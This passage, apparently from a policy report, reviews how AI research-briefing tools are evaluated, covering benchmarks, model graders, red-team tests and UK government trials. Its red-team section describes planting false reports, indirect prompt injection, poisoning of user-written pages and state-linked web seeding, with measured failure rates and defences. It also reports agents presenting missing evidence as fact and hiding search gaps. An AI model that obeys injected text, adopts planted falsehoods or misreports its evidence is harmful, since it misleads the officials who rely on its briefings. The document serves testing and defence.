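Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded all the written work. Gemini rated each full brief on how well the text captured the paper's findings, methods and context, whether every claim could be traced to the paper, how readable the brief was, and how usable its policy implications were. To check Gemini's scores, Wu and colleagues had two people score three models' outputs on ten cases from each of six tasks. The human averages were lower than Gemini's in all 18 comparisons, by up to 5.8 points, but both sets of scores gave the same ranking of the models on five of the six tasks.

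This comparison is only weak support for the grader. Gemini's averages in it are identical to its averages for the whole benchmark, while the human averages cover only the ten sampled cases. The comparison therefore shows that Gemini and the human scorers ranked three models similarly, but not whether they agreed about any particular brief, which an office would need to know before letting a model approve one.

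Wu and colleagues also trained three models to write better briefs. They started with 140,000 pairs, each made up of a policy document and a paper it cited. They used OpenAI's o3 to select the documents that focused on the cited paper and rewrite them in the style of expert briefs, which left 639 training examples. The overall score rose by 7.6 points for LLaMA 3.1 8B, 3.1 for Gemma 3 12B and 2.0 for Gemma 3 27B.

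Wu and colleagues report that the trained Gemma 27B surpassed the much larger DeepSeek-V3, but the scores were 73.43 and 73.35, each with an uncertainty of more than a point. Most of Gemma's gain from training came from summarising passages. Its average on the writing tasks fell from 84.8 to 81.5 because its score for describing a study's methods dropped from 88.1 to 67.3. Its score for full briefs rose from 80.9 to 83.7.

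Each brief in the benchmark covers a single paper, so a high score is no evidence that a model can combine studies that disagree. This limit matters a lot for briefings on frontier research.

### Tests built from policy reports

Checking a claim against its source often takes more than labeling it true or false. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research institute RAND, tested whether AI systems could sort claims about technical policy reports into six categories of truthfulness. The categories were meant to separate problems such as partial inaccuracy, inference and conflicting opinion. The systems chose the right category between 48% and 54% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing among six equally common categories.

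Pascal's *The Mirage of Grounded AI*, a newsletter article that ChatGPT wrote about the full report, lists the categories as explicitly true, true by inference, partly true, a matter of divergent positions, contradicted and unsupported. According to the article, the benchmark has 240 claims from 14 reports, and accuracy rose to 75–80% when the categories were reduced to true and false. In its example, a claim stated that several signs of teacher stress had all risen by a statistically significant amount. An expert rated the claim partly true because the result for one sign, difficulty coping, was not reported as significant, but one system called the whole claim true. Because the article is itself an AI summary of research, officials should check these details in RAND's report before using them.

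Neither RAND's summary nor the newsletter names the models tested. RAND published the results in April 2026, calling them preliminary and the systems baseline configurations. The scores are therefore poor evidence of what the best systems can do in December. A Stanford article, *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, reports a similar difficulty with fine distinctions. Even with web search, fifteen models did poorly at matching the fact-checking site PolitiFact's six-level ratings of more than 6,000 claims.

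RAND's account of how it wrote the test may stay useful longer than the scores. The researchers tried to generate claims automatically, but the systems did poorly at complex ones, and people had to refine or correct much of the output. In Sci2Pol-Bench, by contrast, o3 wrote the claims and human reviewers corrected only three in 850. The models tested scored 89% to 99% on verifying those claims, but 54% to 61% on an older set of mostly medical claims. The two tasks differ in other ways, but an office that lets a model write its test questions may well get an easy test.

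Dzebo and Kappe, at the Stockholm Environment Institute, worked on a much larger scale. They used a language model to extract 81,758 short summaries from 2,164 policy evaluations and audits. Its agreement with human coding was about 85%. Smaller programs then classified the summaries on nine subjects, such as whether a policy was effective. The project's treatment of confidence would also suit scoring briefings, although the project does not score them itself. Each classification gets one of four confidence levels, with stricter thresholds on subjects where the program is less accurate. Classifications with low confidence count for less in the final result.

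The institute's August 2026 brief also shows why a scorer should check tables as well as text. The text gives a mean accuracy of 90%, with 100% on agenda-setting. The table gives 79.7% on agenda-setting, and its nine figures average about 85%.

### Benchmarks of research reports

Deep research agents need a different test, because their reports draw on many sources. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DeepResearch Bench, a benchmark of 100 expert-designed tasks in 22 fields. One score rates a report's quality against a reference report, and another measures whether the cited sources support its claims.

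In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduce a newer benchmark that mainly measures coverage. They started with 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps outwards, building a tree of related facts around each topic. Claude Opus 4.8 chose which links to keep and wrote a research question for each of 144 selections from the trees. The agents saw only the question, and every link in the selection became a point to look for in their answers, making 44,102 points in all, or about 306 per question.

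Huang and colleagues measure a report's breadth (how many main branches of the topic it covers) and depth (how far it follows a chain of related facts). The overall score is √(breadth × depth), so a report with 90% depth and 40% breadth gets 60%, slightly less than the ordinary average of 65%. Among 16 agents, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0% and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research at 49.5%.

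Three experts rated 72 of the reports, and their rankings correlated at 0.83 with the combined score but only 0.60 with a plain count of the points covered. This seems to support weighting in general, although Huang and colleagues base each point's weight on its position in the tree, not on its importance to a decision.

Claude's score of 57% depends on how the test cases were built, so it shouldn't be read as the share of everything worth knowing that Claude found. When Huang and colleagues rebuilt ten cases with a different model, Kimi K2.6, Claude's score on them fell from 56.8% to 40.2%, and its lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. Using Wikipedia as the source of the answer key may also favour some systems. Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.5% with its own web search and 47.9% in a set-up that searched only a copy of Wikipedia. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how each set-up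 conducts research, but searching the source of the answer key probably helped.

DRBench Pro also doesn't penalize false statements. A report could cover a point correctly, add three invented claims and keep its score, so an office would have to measure the rate of unsupported claims separately.

### When models grade models

Checking reports from 16 agents against 44,102 points takes more than 700,000 judgements, so Huang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. On 3,695 judgements that people had reviewed, its agreement with the reviewers was 0.893, where 1 is perfect. Agreement fell to 0.806 when the grader could also mark a point as partly covered. Models are well suited to such narrow questions because they only have to check whether a given fact appears.

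Overall quality is harder for graders to rate, and researchers disagree about how well they do it. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that well-prompted models agree with people at least as well as people agree with each other. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports a consistent result. GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-written research reports and agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 58% of the time. The study used only ten pairs, and the interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

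*LitReview Arena* (2026) cites earlier work in which automatic evaluators often failed to match expert consensus on scientific literature. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) also warns against assuming that model graders are reliable.

Model graders that agree well with people can still all make the same errors. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that model graders' ratings of how wordy a text was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The usual precautions are to use several graders and to reverse the order in which they see the answers, but neither removes a bias that every grader has.

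Graders may also favour models from their own family. *IdeaScientist* (2026) measured this and chose Qwen3.6-27B as its main grader partly because that model's bias was negligible and smaller than Claude 4.8's. An office can reduce this risk by using a grader from a different company than its briefing tool. It should also have a person regrade a random sample, since checking only the doubtful cases would miss confident mistakes.

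### Experts who disagree and answers that age

Human graders also disagree with each other. In *IdeaScientist*, two experts scored the same 50 research proposals, and their scores correlated at only 0.56. The three best model graders correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. People who list the points for a briefing probably differ as much as those experts did. An economist might give the cost of Claude's experiments a weight of 3, and a safety researcher might leave it out.

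In the invented briefing above, giving the cost a weight of 3 would raise coverage from 33% (5/15) to 44% (8/18). A scorer can calculate coverage using each expert's weights and report the range. If one tool beats another under every set of weights, the experts' disagreement does not affect the choice between them.

A list of points also goes out of date. A grader using a list from July 2025 would have marked a briefing wrong for reporting GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 score on FrontierMath's hardest tier. Each point needs a date and a source, and someone has to search for newer results before every round of scoring.

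Another problem with old tests is that newer models may have seen the answers. The 85 expert briefs in Sci2Pol-Bench are published articles, so a model trained after they came out could have read them. Roig (2025) avoids this by generating documents from invented facts. The tester knows every correct answer and can produce a new set whenever the old one leaks. Invented documents work well for testing whether a system finds and reports facts accurately, but they cannot show whether it recognises which of last month's experiments matters most.

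### Scores and decisions

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a brief for policymakers, presents a method for determining which claims about a model the evidence supports. A high score on Sci2Pol-Bench supports the claim that a model can turn one paper into a brief that Gemini rates well, but showing that ministers make better decisions with the model's help would require different evidence.

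A briefing that contained every point in the table above except DeepMind's October finding would have 80% weighted coverage. A legislator could still vote the wrong way because of that one omission. Experts can reduce this risk by marking a few points as essential and failing any briefing that omits one of them, whatever its weighted coverage.

Even a full score measures only the document. A legislator might skip the essential paragraph, misunderstand it or have good reasons to vote against what it suggests. To measure the effect on decisions, testers would have to give similar officials different briefings on the same question, then compare their choices and reasons with those of people who had studied all the evidence.

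## Testing a briefing system by trying to make it fail

A score for coverage or unsupported claims measures how a tool performs on typical questions. Red-teaming means testing a tool by trying to make it fail. The tester chooses the hardest conditions the tool could plausibly face and looks for the worst result. A tool could average 90% coverage and still repeat every planted falsehood it found. An ordinary benchmark would not reveal this, because it contains no planted falsehoods.

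*SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) follows rules that keep such a test fair. The user's question is innocent, the tester adds at most one unreliable page to the search results, and every agent gets the same page. The failure rates measure how easily that page misleads an agent, not how often the agent fails in everyday use.

### Six tests for one question

For the question of how much AI is speeding up AI research, an office could run these six tests. Each changes one thing.

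| Test | What the tester changes | What stays constant | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | Asks how the speed-up in Google DeepMind's October report compares with the one in *TasteVal* | All sources | The briefing makes the comparison without saying that DeepMind found no significant speed-up |
| Retracted paper | Adds a relevant paper that its journal has retracted | The question and other sources | The briefing uses the finding without a warning |
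| Conflicting sources | Adds a sound study that disagrees with one already in the file | The question and other sources | The briefing omits one study or averages the two |
| Missing source | Removes DeepMind's October report and every page that repeats its finding | The question and other sources | The briefing states DeepMind's overall speed-up as fact |
| Planted report | Adds an invented report that AI has tripled the pace of research | The question and all true sources | The briefing adopts the claim as its own conclusion |
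| Text addressed to the model | Adds a sentence to a true document telling the model what to conclude | The question and all the evidence | The briefing obeys the sentence |

The tester also needs runs with nothing altered. These runs show whether the tool normally gives a sound answer, and they expose a tool that passes the other tests only by refusing to conclude anything.

### False premises and retracted papers

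*MultiHoax* (2025) reports that recent models easily handle simple false premises. A useful test therefore embeds the false premise in a longer question. Hu and colleagues mark an answer to such a question as correct only if it identifies or corrects the same false premise as the answer key. A briefing that objected to something else, such as a lack of data, would fail.

In two tests, AI tools often mishandled retracted papers. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* tested nine free tools, and the best, ChatGPT 5, correctly handled 8 of 15 retracted papers. Consensus, SciSpace and ScienceOS, which their makers market for scientific use, did not give a fully correct set of answers for any paper. In the other test, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, researchers asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 papers that journals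 had retracted or critics had publicly questioned. They submitted each paper 30 times, and none of the 6,510 replies mentioned the retractions or criticisms.

Training data may partly explain why a briefing system misses retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that one open collection of papers for training models contains about 12,229 retracted ones. For 79% of a sample of these, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Search can supply the missing information. The librarian Aaron Tay, in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, reports that the deep research tools he tried flagged a well-publicised retraction. A tester should therefore choose an obscure one.

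Ordinary software could do much of this work. The catalogue OpenAlex correctly flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers in the training-data study, so a program could check every paper a briefing cites against it. But those papers had all been retracted at least two years earlier, and the catalogue may be slow to record new retractions.

### Conflicting and missing sources

Before running a test with conflicting sources, the tester has to write down what a good answer would do. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts conflicts into types and gives the desired behaviour for each. In the paper's tests, models often handled conflicts badly. Telling them to reason about the conflict helped considerably but left much room for improvement.

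Removing a decisive source takes care, because another page may repeat its information. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) kept a question only if none of the top 50 search results contained the answer after the source articles were removed. If an agent then answers correctly, it must have relied on the model's memory. A briefing that gives a correct figure from memory still fails the test if it presents the figure as a search result.

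Agents often answer even when the evidence they need is missing. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) deleted the decisive passages for a set of Wikipedia questions. A small Qwen model declined to answer 47% of the time before standard training that rewarded only correct answers, and 3% to 14% of the time afterward, as Kalai and colleagues' account of guessing would predict. In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), every model did worse when it searched a web without the supporting evidence than when it did not search at all.

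The newest models differ in how often they warn the reader that they may have missed something. *MExAS* (2026) examined the final messages of agents that had searched large document collections. In 184 of 200 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the final message gave no sign that the search might be incomplete, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 acknowledged this in 72 of 100 runs.

A tester can make the test harder by having the user vouch for the missing source, with a line such as "I've already checked DeepMind's figures and they're fine." *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents responded more to this kind of assurance than to the evidence being missing.

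### Planted false reports

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, planted false documents in 100 research tasks. They tested two open-source research frameworks, each with three models, and counted a failure only when the final report endorsed the false conclusion. No report endorsed it without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. Google's Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one planted document and 54% with three.

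All three models in the open-source frameworks had classified every planted document as misleading when the researchers asked them to check it. However, they often did not recognise the falsehoods while writing a report.

Timing mattered most. The failure rate was 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% during it, and 85.5% just before the agent wrote its conclusions. An aide who forwards one last report as the agent starts writing would create the riskiest of these conditions. Appearance also mattered, with documents that looked like academic papers succeeding 61.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for social media posts.

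In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four small invented internets and put one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although there was no limit on how many true articles it could read. It made about as many searches and page visits as before, and the models in the study remained highly confident in their wrong answers. People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. They were a small group tested on one of the four internets, so their scores mainly show that the questions were answerable.

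Zhu and colleagues' false documents did almost as well at the bottom of the results (64.5%) as at the top (66.2%), which is evidence against Shah and Ozgur's suspicion that agents trust whatever comes first.

Several copies of a falsehood can mislead a system more often than one. In Yang and colleagues' tests of four agents built on small open models, one false page overturned 29% to 48% of previously correct answers, and eight reworded copies overturned 58% to 66%. Gemini's failure rate also doubled between one document and three, but Zhu and colleagues found little increase beyond the first document in the open-source frameworks. Extra documents may have affected those frameworks less because they received ten results per search. Yang and colleagues' agents received only three passages per search, so the copies crowded out the true source. When the agents did find that source, eight copies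 misled them no more often than one.

Some models can distinguish a claim that is merely repeated from one that is independently confirmed. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of pages that all repeated a claim from one weak source, such as an anonymous forum post. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29% to 96% of cases. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models did so in 0% to 5% of cases, and still accepted 79% to 100% of claims that had independent support.

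### Text addressed to the model

A web page or uploaded file can contain instructions meant for the model instead of the human reader. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lower rate, 100 independent attempts would still have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The competition covered coding, computer use and other tool use, so its rates may not apply to briefings.

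Dong and colleagues compared hidden instructions with other kinds of bad material in 300 test cases, using 17 models and three agent designs. The lowest overall failure rate was 4.6%, for a Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent that chose its own searches, and the highest was 90.5%, for GPT-4.1 mini in a simple design with one fixed search.

Moving GPT-4.1 mini from the simple design to a deep research design cut its failure rate on hidden instructions (prompt injection) from 88.9% to 9.4%, but its failure rate on misinformation fell only from 96.7% to 77.2%. If a vendor reports good results on prompt injection, an office therefore cannot assume that the tool will also resist a false report that contains no instructions.

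### Who seeds the web

Some groups already publish material that appears to be aimed at AI systems. The best-known case is the Pravda network, whose sites republish content from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote an audit of the network for the monitoring company NewsGuard, cites an estimate of 182 domains and 3.6 million articles a year. The Decoder reported that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, had warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots more than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

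In its March 2025 audit, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. According to Ridl, a site about Russian politics, the chatbots repeated the falsehood in 34% of responses, debunked it in 48% and gave no answer in 18%.

Later that year, researchers in Manchester and Bern disputed the network's reach. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites. The researchers attributed this more to a shortage of reliable pages on some topics than to successful manipulation.

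Different prompts could account for much of the gap between 34% and 5%. NewsGuard started from stories it knew the network had spread, so its 34% is closer to a worst case. Its audit also does not establish that the network caused the errors, because only 56 of the 450 answers (12%) linked to the network, which mostly copies claims that also appear elsewhere. Both audits are more than a year old, and neither tested briefings on technical research.

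Companies have a commercial reason to try the same thing. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) simulated adding a short promotion for an invented product to a public discussion page that agents often retrieve. One open-source agent, Co-STORM, received the altered page in 60.6% of runs and named the product in 30.7% of its reports. After news of the work spread, several online communities told the researchers about being targeted in real attempts to influence AI answers.

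Exposure to user-written pages varies by tool. They made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations in this study and 0.4% of OpenAI's. The study's questions were mostly about consumer topics, where such pages are common, so a briefing on AI research would probably cite fewer of them.

### How many runs a test needs

The same agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), pairs of runs on identical financial data reached different conclusions 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analysed 60,000 agent runs and found that results varied even when the temperature was set to zero.

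If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a fault that appears in 5% of runs, the chance of not seeing it in ten runs is about 60% (0.95¹⁰ = 0.599).

| How often the fault appears | Chance that 10 runs miss it | Chance that 60 runs miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% of runs | 60% | 5% |
| 1% of runs | 90% | 55% |

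A small test plan for the AI research question could use 420 runs, with 60 for each of the six tests and 60 with nothing altered. Running one planted report 60 times would show little about how the system handles other reports, so the tester should write six versions of each test and run each ten times. The versions could vary the wording of the question, the style of the planted report or the choice of retracted paper.

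To pass, a tool must have no failures in the 60 runs of each test and give a sound answer in at least 54 of the 60 unaltered runs. A tool that fails in 5% of a test's runs would have only a 5% chance of passing that test. But a tool that fails in only 1% of runs would still have a 45% chance of failing the test. Allowing one failure in 93 runs would keep the first tool's chance of passing at 5% and raise the second tool's from 55% to 76%.

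Staff should run the tests on uploaded files or a private document collection, and never publish false reports on the live web. A model can do most of the grading because the failures are narrowly defined. Zhu and colleagues' grader matched human judgments on 99.7% of 300 reports. Many current tools would probably fail at least one test, but an office could still use one if it compensated for the weakness, for example by looking up every cited paper in OpenAlex.

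### Defences and their measured effects

The table shows how often agents adopted a false or weakly supported claim with and without various defences. The GPT-5.4 results come from *DRNOISE* and cover tasks that the model solved without the false summary. Zhu and colleagues tested DeerFlow, an open-source research framework, with three models, and Jiao and colleagues tested GPT-4o.

| Defence | System | Without it | With it |
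|---|---|---|---|
| General instruction to verify evidence | GPT-5.4 | 84% | 69% |
| Instruction to check summaries against the underlying records | GPT-5.4 | 84% | 20–21% |
| Instruction to verify throughout the research | DeerFlow | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| Second agent checks the finished report | DeerFlow | 60–76% | 20–58% |
| Both DeerFlow defences | DeerFlow | 60–76% | 15–62% |
| Label on each claim stating how well its source supports it | GPT-4o | 76% | 3% |

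The specific instruction given to GPT-5.4 worked much better than the general one, but whoever wrote it knew what kind of attack to expect. Combining the DeerFlow defences helped two models but left the third slightly worse off than either defence did alone. The second agent searched the same contaminated sources, so it could find the false document again and believe it.

The label addresses a fault in how models pass work to each other. When asked directly, GPT-4o correctly identified 97 of 100 claims as weakly sourced. But another step that had only GPT-4o's written summary presented 76 of those claims as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict cut this number to 3. West Midlands Police needed a similar label on the email about the West Ham match.

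Warnings about unreliable websites had little effect in Dong and colleagues' tests. A filter that removed suspicious pages roughly halved failures, although it caught only 44% of the bad pages. Making an agent search more also helped. GPT-4.1 mini failed 50% of the time with three required searches and 37% with nine. Zhang and colleagues could block their attack by removing all user-written pages, but the reports got worse.

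Developers can also train agents to keep looking for the original source. Yang and colleagues trained three small models this way. The models then followed eight false copies about 30% of the time, compared with 58% to 73% for agents without the training.

### Do artificial tests exaggerate the risk?

Most briefings will never involve a false report written to deceive. Test designers also choose cases that are likely to cause failures. Dong and colleagues, for example, kept only cases that had already fooled a small baseline model. In their sample of ordinary searches, 4.3% of top results came from content farms or similar sites, and a low-quality page is not necessarily false.

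The risk in everyday use depends on how often an agent encounters a false report as well as how often it accepts one. If an agent encountered a convincing false report on the main point of one briefing in 100, and accepted half of those reports, one briefing in 200 would be wrong for this reason. An office that produced 1,000 briefings a year would send out about five such briefings.

That average could be badly misleading for a contested decision. A bill to regulate AI laboratories would give companies and campaigners a reason to publish slanted material on the question a legislator is likely to ask. The tests are also lenient in some respects, because Dong and colleagues added only one bad page, put it last in the results and left the true pages in place.

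Red-team results are better for finding weaknesses and comparing tools than for predicting how many briefings will be wrong. To estimate the everyday error rate, an office would have to check a random sample of the briefings it used.

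## What trials in government and policy institutes found

Several British government bodies have tried AI tools on real policy work. These trials avoid the artificial conditions of a red-team test, but most of them measured how much time staff saved or asked staff for their opinions. Neither measures accuracy, so a briefing sent to a minister could do well on both and still contain a false figure.

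### Two researchers, one topic

Between January and March 2024, the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that began inside the British government, compared an evidence review done with AI to one done without it. BIT worked with the culture department and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes how two junior researchers, one using AI and the other not, separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects British growth and productivity. Both had worked at BIT for about two years and had written evidence reviews before. They had the same instructions, search terms and rules for choosing studies.

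The researcher who used AI found studies with Elicit and Consensus, two search tools for academic papers. Claude 2 then screened and summarised the papers, and Claude 2 and ChatGPT-4 helped with the drafting. The researcher checked the output and made the final choice of studies.

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidate studies | 23 | 16 | −30% |
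| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 | +40% |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 | −56% |
| Writing the synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 | −43% |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 | +48% |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 | −23% |

BIT's AI-assisted first draft took 63.5 hours, against 99.5 for the human one, a saving of 36 hours (36%). Revision then used up almost nine of the hours saved. Reviewers found the AI-assisted draft stilted and repetitive, with unconnected findings, and one compared it to an "undergrad essay". But some reviewers knew which draft was which, and they trusted the human one more because its author could explain every decision. Knowing this may have made them judge the AI-assisted draft more harshly.

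The trial had only one researcher in each group, so it cannot separate the effect of the tools from the difference between two people. If BIT's researchers normally took 85 to 150 hours to write such a review without AI, a time of 90.5 hours would be unremarkable, but the normal range cannot be estimated from one unaided researcher. Egan and colleagues themselves call the exercise a case study whose results do not generalise.

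### Four references in common

The two reviews together cited 38 studies. Sixteen appeared only in the human review, 18 only in the AI-assisted one, and four (about 10%) in both.

Two competent people could easily produce an overlap that small. If the topic had 100 equally suitable studies and the researchers picked 20 and 22 of them at random, their selections would have an average of 4.4 studies in common (20 × 22 / 100). The topic was broad, and the search tools also differed. When BIT put the same question to Google Scholar and Elicit, the first pages of results had no paper in common.

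To find out which list was better, BIT would have needed a standard to compare them with, such as a set of essential studies that specialists had agreed on beforehand. Egan and colleagues suggest this for future trials. Without such a standard, the differences between the lists don't show which is better. Eight of the 22 studies in the AI-assisted review dated from 2000 to 2009, compared with one of the 20 in the human review, so a minister interested in the latest technology might prefer the human list. However, 11 of the AI-assisted review's studies focused on the United Kingdom, compared with four of the human review's, so a minister who wanted British evidence might prefer the AI-assisted list.

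Egan and colleagues also compared the reviews' conclusions. Each review named six ways in which new technology affects growth, and BIT judged four of these pairs to be similar. One of the four, on cost barriers, is less similar than that suggests. The human review said that larger firms are better able to absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review said that new technology can lower costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. Both statements could be true, but a minister deciding whether to subsidise small firms might act differently depending on which review they read.

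The study describes individual errors but gives no error rate for either review. Claude once reported that a paper did not cover the United Kingdom, because the paper mentioned the country only in a footnote. Claude made more mistakes when combining many summaries than when reading one paper at a time. Later research on deep research agents found the same pattern.

### Nineteen reports for the Foreign Office

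The Knowledge for Development and Diplomacy (K4DD) programme answers research questions from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, usually within one or two months. Between October 2024 and April 2025, ten of its researchers used AI tools on 19 real outputs. Most were rapid evidence reviews, which take six days of desk research. *Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without naming the tools, which were a general chatbot, a research assistant that searches academic papers, and software for systematic reviews.

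The programme banned researchers from uploading documents, for legal and confidentiality reasons, and asked them not to use AI to generate text for the reviews. The pilot therefore tested the tools mainly as research aids. The tools helped most at the start, when researchers were getting to know a topic or working out what the question meant, and less with judging the quality of sources.

Researchers sorted the outputs into four categories by how easy the tool was to use and how much it helped answer the question. They judged the tools "ideal" for four outputs, "tolerable" for one, "superficial" for 11 and "no use" for three.

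Opinions of speed were better than opinions of quality, so the pilot would have looked like a success if it had asked only about speed. Comments on speed were positive for 44% of outputs and negative for 6%, while comments on quality were positive for 22% and negative for 28%. The rest were mixed. These percentages fit a total of 18 outputs, so one seems to be missing. Across three polls of the researchers, average scores ranged from 3.2 to 4.0 out of 5 for speed and from 2.5 to 2.9 for quality.

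The tools performed poorly on complex questions. The Foreign Office often asks about new or very specific subjects, on which the evidence is fragmented and contested. The research assistant tended to select frequently cited papers, typically by academics in the global North, and the chatbot could use only public information. Questions about how much AI is speeding up AI research pose a similar problem, because some of the most important evidence is in company reports too recent for many papers to have cited.

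The systematic review software failed for a different reason. Researchers tried to add it to their existing process for summarising new evidence on mpox, but it did not fit. Avis and colleagues think it might have worked if they had designed the process around it.

All of these results are the researchers' own judgements. Nobody wrote the same reports without AI for comparison, and no independent reviewer checked the reports' accuracy. The researchers' attitudes to AI may have influenced their answers, and those attitudes changed during the pilot. None of the ten described themselves as a careful optimist at the start, but three did by the end.

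### Redbox and its accuracy

Redbox, the tool that let British officials ask questions about their own files, had far more users than either trial. The Incubator for AI (i.AI), a government team, built it. According to *Building better government*, i.AI's page about its tools, more than 6,000 people used Redbox, in 150,000 chats containing 1.3 million messages.

DSIT's official record of Redbox, published in April 2025, contains no accuracy figure. It mentions that Redbox passed i.AI's testing but gives no results. Redbox offered versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and its stated purpose was to provide access to models, "not to evaluate, improve or rank them". Users could rate each answer from one star ("not helpful") to five ("very helpful"), and the developers reviewed the ratings every month.

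Star ratings are a poor check on accuracy, because an official who has not read a document cannot tell what its summary left out. In a small July 2024 trial described in Global Government Forum's *Digital Leaders Study 2024*, researchers avoided this problem by giving Redbox ten interview transcripts they had already analysed. They informally judged the quality of its answers "generally high, though with some poorer answers".

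According to the DSIT record, i.AI also learned that some officials never uploaded anything to Redbox and used it like a search engine, which could give less reliable answers than an internet search. Redbox could not search the web or follow links, so an official who asked how much AI was speeding up AI research without uploading anything would have received an answer from a model's training data, with no recent evidence. Uploading a paper would have helped, but Redbox converted files to plain text and could lose tables and footnotes, where researchers often put their caveats.

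The builders also found that detailed background instructions improved results on some tasks but produced confusing answers on others. They decided to add as little as possible to the underlying models.

i.AI retired Redbox at the end of 2025 because departments could by then use commercial products such as Copilot and Gemini. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) reports a later letter from the digital minister, Ian Murray, about the closure of several AI pilots. They included Redbox and Parlex, a research assistant for parliamentary records. Murray wrote that the pilots had shown how AI can improve efficiency, but that newer and widely available platforms had overtaken several of them. The closure is therefore no evidence that Redbox was inaccurate, and its popularity is no evidence that it was accurate.

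### A checker instead of a chatbot

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) adapted Redbox's code for its own staff and tested it with about 200 people from December 2024 to March 2025. According to DBT's official record, this version used Claude 3 Sonnet and could draw on the government's website and Wikipedia as well as uploaded files. Users could report incorrect or incomplete answers, but only when they noticed the errors. The record lists a formal framework for evaluating performance as a future step. It includes the model's scores on general benchmarks, such as 79% on a reasoning test, but these are weak evidence of how well the model could summarise a trade negotiation.

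*From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the tool changed after the trial. DBT Assist offers tools for particular jobs instead of a blank chat box. One gathers information about companies from internal databases, and another, the Submissions Checker, criticises a draft before it goes to a minister. A policy adviser called the checker "an independent pair of eyes" and praised how it questions a document's arguments and evidence.

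A model can introduce errors when it writes a briefing, but if an official writes it and the model only checks it, any faults the model misses were already in the draft. The model may still make a bad suggestion or leave the official too confident in the draft. The adviser's praise is encouraging, but Dennen and Chernbumroong don't report how many faults the checker finds. DBT could measure this by inserting known errors into old submissions, then counting how many the tool catches and how often it flags something correct.

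### Minutes saved and the time to check

Trials of Microsoft Copilot involved many more staff, though briefing was only one of its uses. The average saving across 12 departments was 26 minutes a day, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 2nd June 2025* (2025). The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran a six-month trial with 3,549 staff and found a saving of 19 minutes a day, according to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026). In that trial, 73% reported better work, though this measures opinion rather than the quality of the work.

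DBT's trial with 1,000 staff had less favourable results. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reports that Copilot saved time on most tasks, especially writing, but made scheduling and image generation slower. The evaluation found no evidence that the time savings had improved productivity. According to DBT's own report, the study had no comparison group and relied mainly on diaries, which 32% of participants completed.

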